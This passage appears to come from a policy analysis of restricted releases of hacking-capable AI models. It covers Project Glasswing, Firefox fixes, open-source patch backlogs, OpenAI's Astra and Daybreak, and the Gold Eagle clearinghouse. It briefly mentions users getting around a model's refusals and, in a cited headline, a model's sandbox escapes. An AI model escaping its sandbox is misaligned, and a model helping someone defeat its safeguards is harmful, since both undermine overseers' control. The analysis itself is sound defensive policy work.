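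In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including power, water and health care providers. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Two hundred participants are at most 0.1 percent of that number.

The number of partners understates the programme's coverage, because one partner's code can run on millions of machines. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. But a hospital that relies on a partner's software still has to install the repair itself. Commey's assumed reach of 0.48 for a defender-first window is somewhere between the coverage found by counting partners and that found by counting everyone who relies on their software, and neither count confirms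 it.

### Firefox

Mozilla reported the clearest success. Version 150 of its Firefox browser, released two weeks after Glasswing began, fixed 271 flaws found with the restricted model, according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026). Bobby Holley, Firefox's technology chief, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively."

An earlier search of Firefox provides a baseline. Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, found 22 flaws in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025.

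Mythos Preview therefore led to about 12 times as many fixes, but the better model may not explain the whole increase. In a post quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026), Mozilla says its team had been working around the clock with AI models since February. By the second search, the team had more practice and may have covered more of the code. Mozilla also used an early version of Mythos Preview, so its head start probably began before the public launch.

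Mozilla could move quickly because it writes and fixes Firefox itself and sends the updates to users. Even so, the later experimental attacks with GLM-5.3 succeeded by using fixes that users had not yet received.

### Thousands of findings, hundreds of patches

The total number of flaws that partners have repaired is unknown. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. One partner, Cloudflare, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The update gives no total for partners' patches and explains that publishing details too early would put users at risk.

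Public figures are available for open-source projects, many of which Anthropic scanned itself. The table combines May figures quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and figures from the dashboard Anthropic updated in November (Anthropic, 2026). The May total for possible flaws comes from Anthropic's update.

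| Open-source flaws | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the reported flaws and under 2 percent of all the possible ones. Between May and November, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports still open, though many may not need a fix.

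In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the early reports were more than 90 days old, so the first reason no longer applied to them.

Anthropic also sells a tool that scans a company's own code with a publicly available model. In its first three weeks, customers using Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source patching largely because the customers were repairing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually depend on volunteers. The two sets of flaws may differ in severity, but the comparison suggests that the number of repairs depends more on who has to make them than on whether the model is restricted.

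### Disputed counts

Critics question the number of repairs and the quality of the findings. Seven months into the project, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. The total on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 over the same two months. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, so the ledger probably misses many repairs. Anthropic had not responded to questions when *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the lower figure.

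How good the findings look depends on who judges them. Outside security firms confirmed 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed, counting a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainer didn't consider it worth fixing. Maintainers are stricter. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer project curl, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had nine still to assess. Curl is only one project, and nearly two thirds of the reports Anthropic has sent to maintainers went out without an outside check.

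Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers. A model that valued each repair by Claude's rating would therefore overstate the benefit of the head start.

### When others caught up

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI was already selling the comparable GPT-5.5. In August, about four months after Glasswing began, the open-weight GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on one benchmark.

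A few weeks after GLM-5.3 appeared, the dashboard listed 421 patches for more than 26,000 possible flaws. If Anthropic had published Mythos in late September, at the end of the 168-day window from *The Oracle's Gambit*, most of the flaws the model had found in open-source software would still have been unpatched.

Selected defenders may get a new advantage when the next model arrives. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a successor in November that it says is better at finding flaws. Restricting each new model could keep defenders ahead even though each advantage is temporary, but it would also add to the backlog of repairs each time.

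### Astra and Daybreak

OpenAI restricted one ability of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. Astra was the first of its models that OpenAI rated at the Critical level for hacking, and the company began releasing it on 3 September 2026. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full abilities at first, and that it would widen access and loosen the safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

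Releasing a model widely but having it refuse dangerous requests forgoes less benefit, because most users can still use it for everything else. But the delay lasts only as long as the refusals work. A customer who gets around them has the capability immediately, whereas someone outside Glasswing first had to get access to Mythos.

Astra's restriction began too recently to show how long an equivalent takes to appear. To estimate the restriction's value, an analyst would also need to know how many defenders have the full version and how many repairs they have completed.

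### A clearinghouse for flaws

The American government has tried to speed up repairs directly. On 14 July 2026, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, and said the clearinghouse was already receiving findings. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that it is based in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security.

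The White House's Gold Eagle initiative checks reports of software flaws, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to vendors through an existing disclosure system, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Participation is voluntary. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) says the initiative mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them. The White House declined to name the companies involved.

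Removing duplicates could save a lot of work, because they make up almost a quarter of the entries in Anthropic's ledger and each one that reaches a maintainer takes time away from repairs. Experts in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) acknowledged that the clearinghouse could also help organisations decide which patches to install first, but they thought the government's promises were overblown. The announcement included no figures for flaws received or repaired.

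The executive order behind Gold Eagle also called for a separate system that would let officials review an advanced model up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, KRDO reports. At Commey's baseline rates, selected defenders with a 30-day window have only an 18 percent chance of finishing repairs before adversaries find a substitute.

### Inputs for the models

The next table sets out what is known about the main inputs to a model of delay.

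| Case | Length of window | Defenders covered | Known repairs | Time to an equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Almost 9 months | Four research groups | None possible | 6 months |
| Mythos Preview | No end date at launch | About 50 organisations, later about 200 | 271 flaws in Firefox and 629 in open-source projects | About 4 months on one benchmark |
| Astra's full hacking abilities | Open-ended | A small group of testers | Unknown | Unknown |
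| Gold Eagle | No restriction on a model | Unnamed volunteers | Unknown | Does not apply |

Anthropic's dashboard allows a rough check of Commey's assumed deployment rate of 2.5 a year. Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches recorded by November were for those flaws, maintainers had fixed only 39 percent of them after at least 164 days. At a constant rate, that is about 1.1 repairs per flaw per year, or an average wait of nearly 11 months.

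If an open-weight equivalent always arrives after exactly four months, the lower rate cuts the chance of finishing in time from 57 to about 31 percent. The true rate could be higher, because some reports needed no fix and Anthropic misses some patches. It could also be lower, because many of the 629 patches must be for flaws reported after May.

The estimate applies to open-source maintainers, most of whom received reports and not the model itself. Mozilla was much faster. A model with a single deployment rate would underestimate the speed of companies like Mozilla or overestimate that of volunteers.

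### No control group

None of these cases shows what would have happened under a different release policy. Mozilla might have found many of the same 271 flaws with GPT-5.5 or a longer search with Opus 4.6. Garrity found that 18 flaws in the ledger had been patched before Anthropic reported them, so defenders without Anthropic's help were finding some of the same problems. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's results and AISI's tests make that hard to accept, but they do not show how much of the improvement required a restricted model.

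Prevented attacks also leave no record. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, and it took this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But the number could be low because people repaired the flaws in time. If attackers would otherwise have exploited ten of them, the programme prevented eight exploitations, yet the published count would still be two, the same as if it had prevented none.

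Comparing attacks before and after a release does not solve the problem, because too much else changes. In October 2026, PHP's maintainers announced a patch for two critical flaws. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as saying that his company had seen thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and millions later. The following month, Cybernews' *Treasury, CIA, ODNI, FBI hacked* described breaches at several American agencies, including the Treasury. Neither episode shows that Glasswing or Gold Eagle failed, because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without them.

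### Developers reporting on themselves

Most of the evidence comes from companies with an interest in the result. Anthropic chooses which successes to describe, and a reputation for building dangerous but useful models helps it sell them. OpenAI evaluated its own decision to hold back GPT-2.

For each finding, Anthropic's ledger lists a cryptographic fingerprint of the details, which outsiders can compare with the full report once Anthropic publishes it. This makes it difficult to alter a finding afterwards. The fingerprint does not show whether the flaw was serious, whether anyone else already knew about it or how many users have installed the patch.

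A developer could produce stronger evidence by admitting equally qualified applicants in random order and comparing how many flaws the early and later groups repaired. Anthropic instead chose organisations whose failure would affect the most people. That is sensible for protection, but it makes them hard to compare fairly with everyone else. Even a random order would measure only the extra repairs, not the number of attacks they prevented, partly because one organisation's repairs to shared software also protect those still waiting for access.
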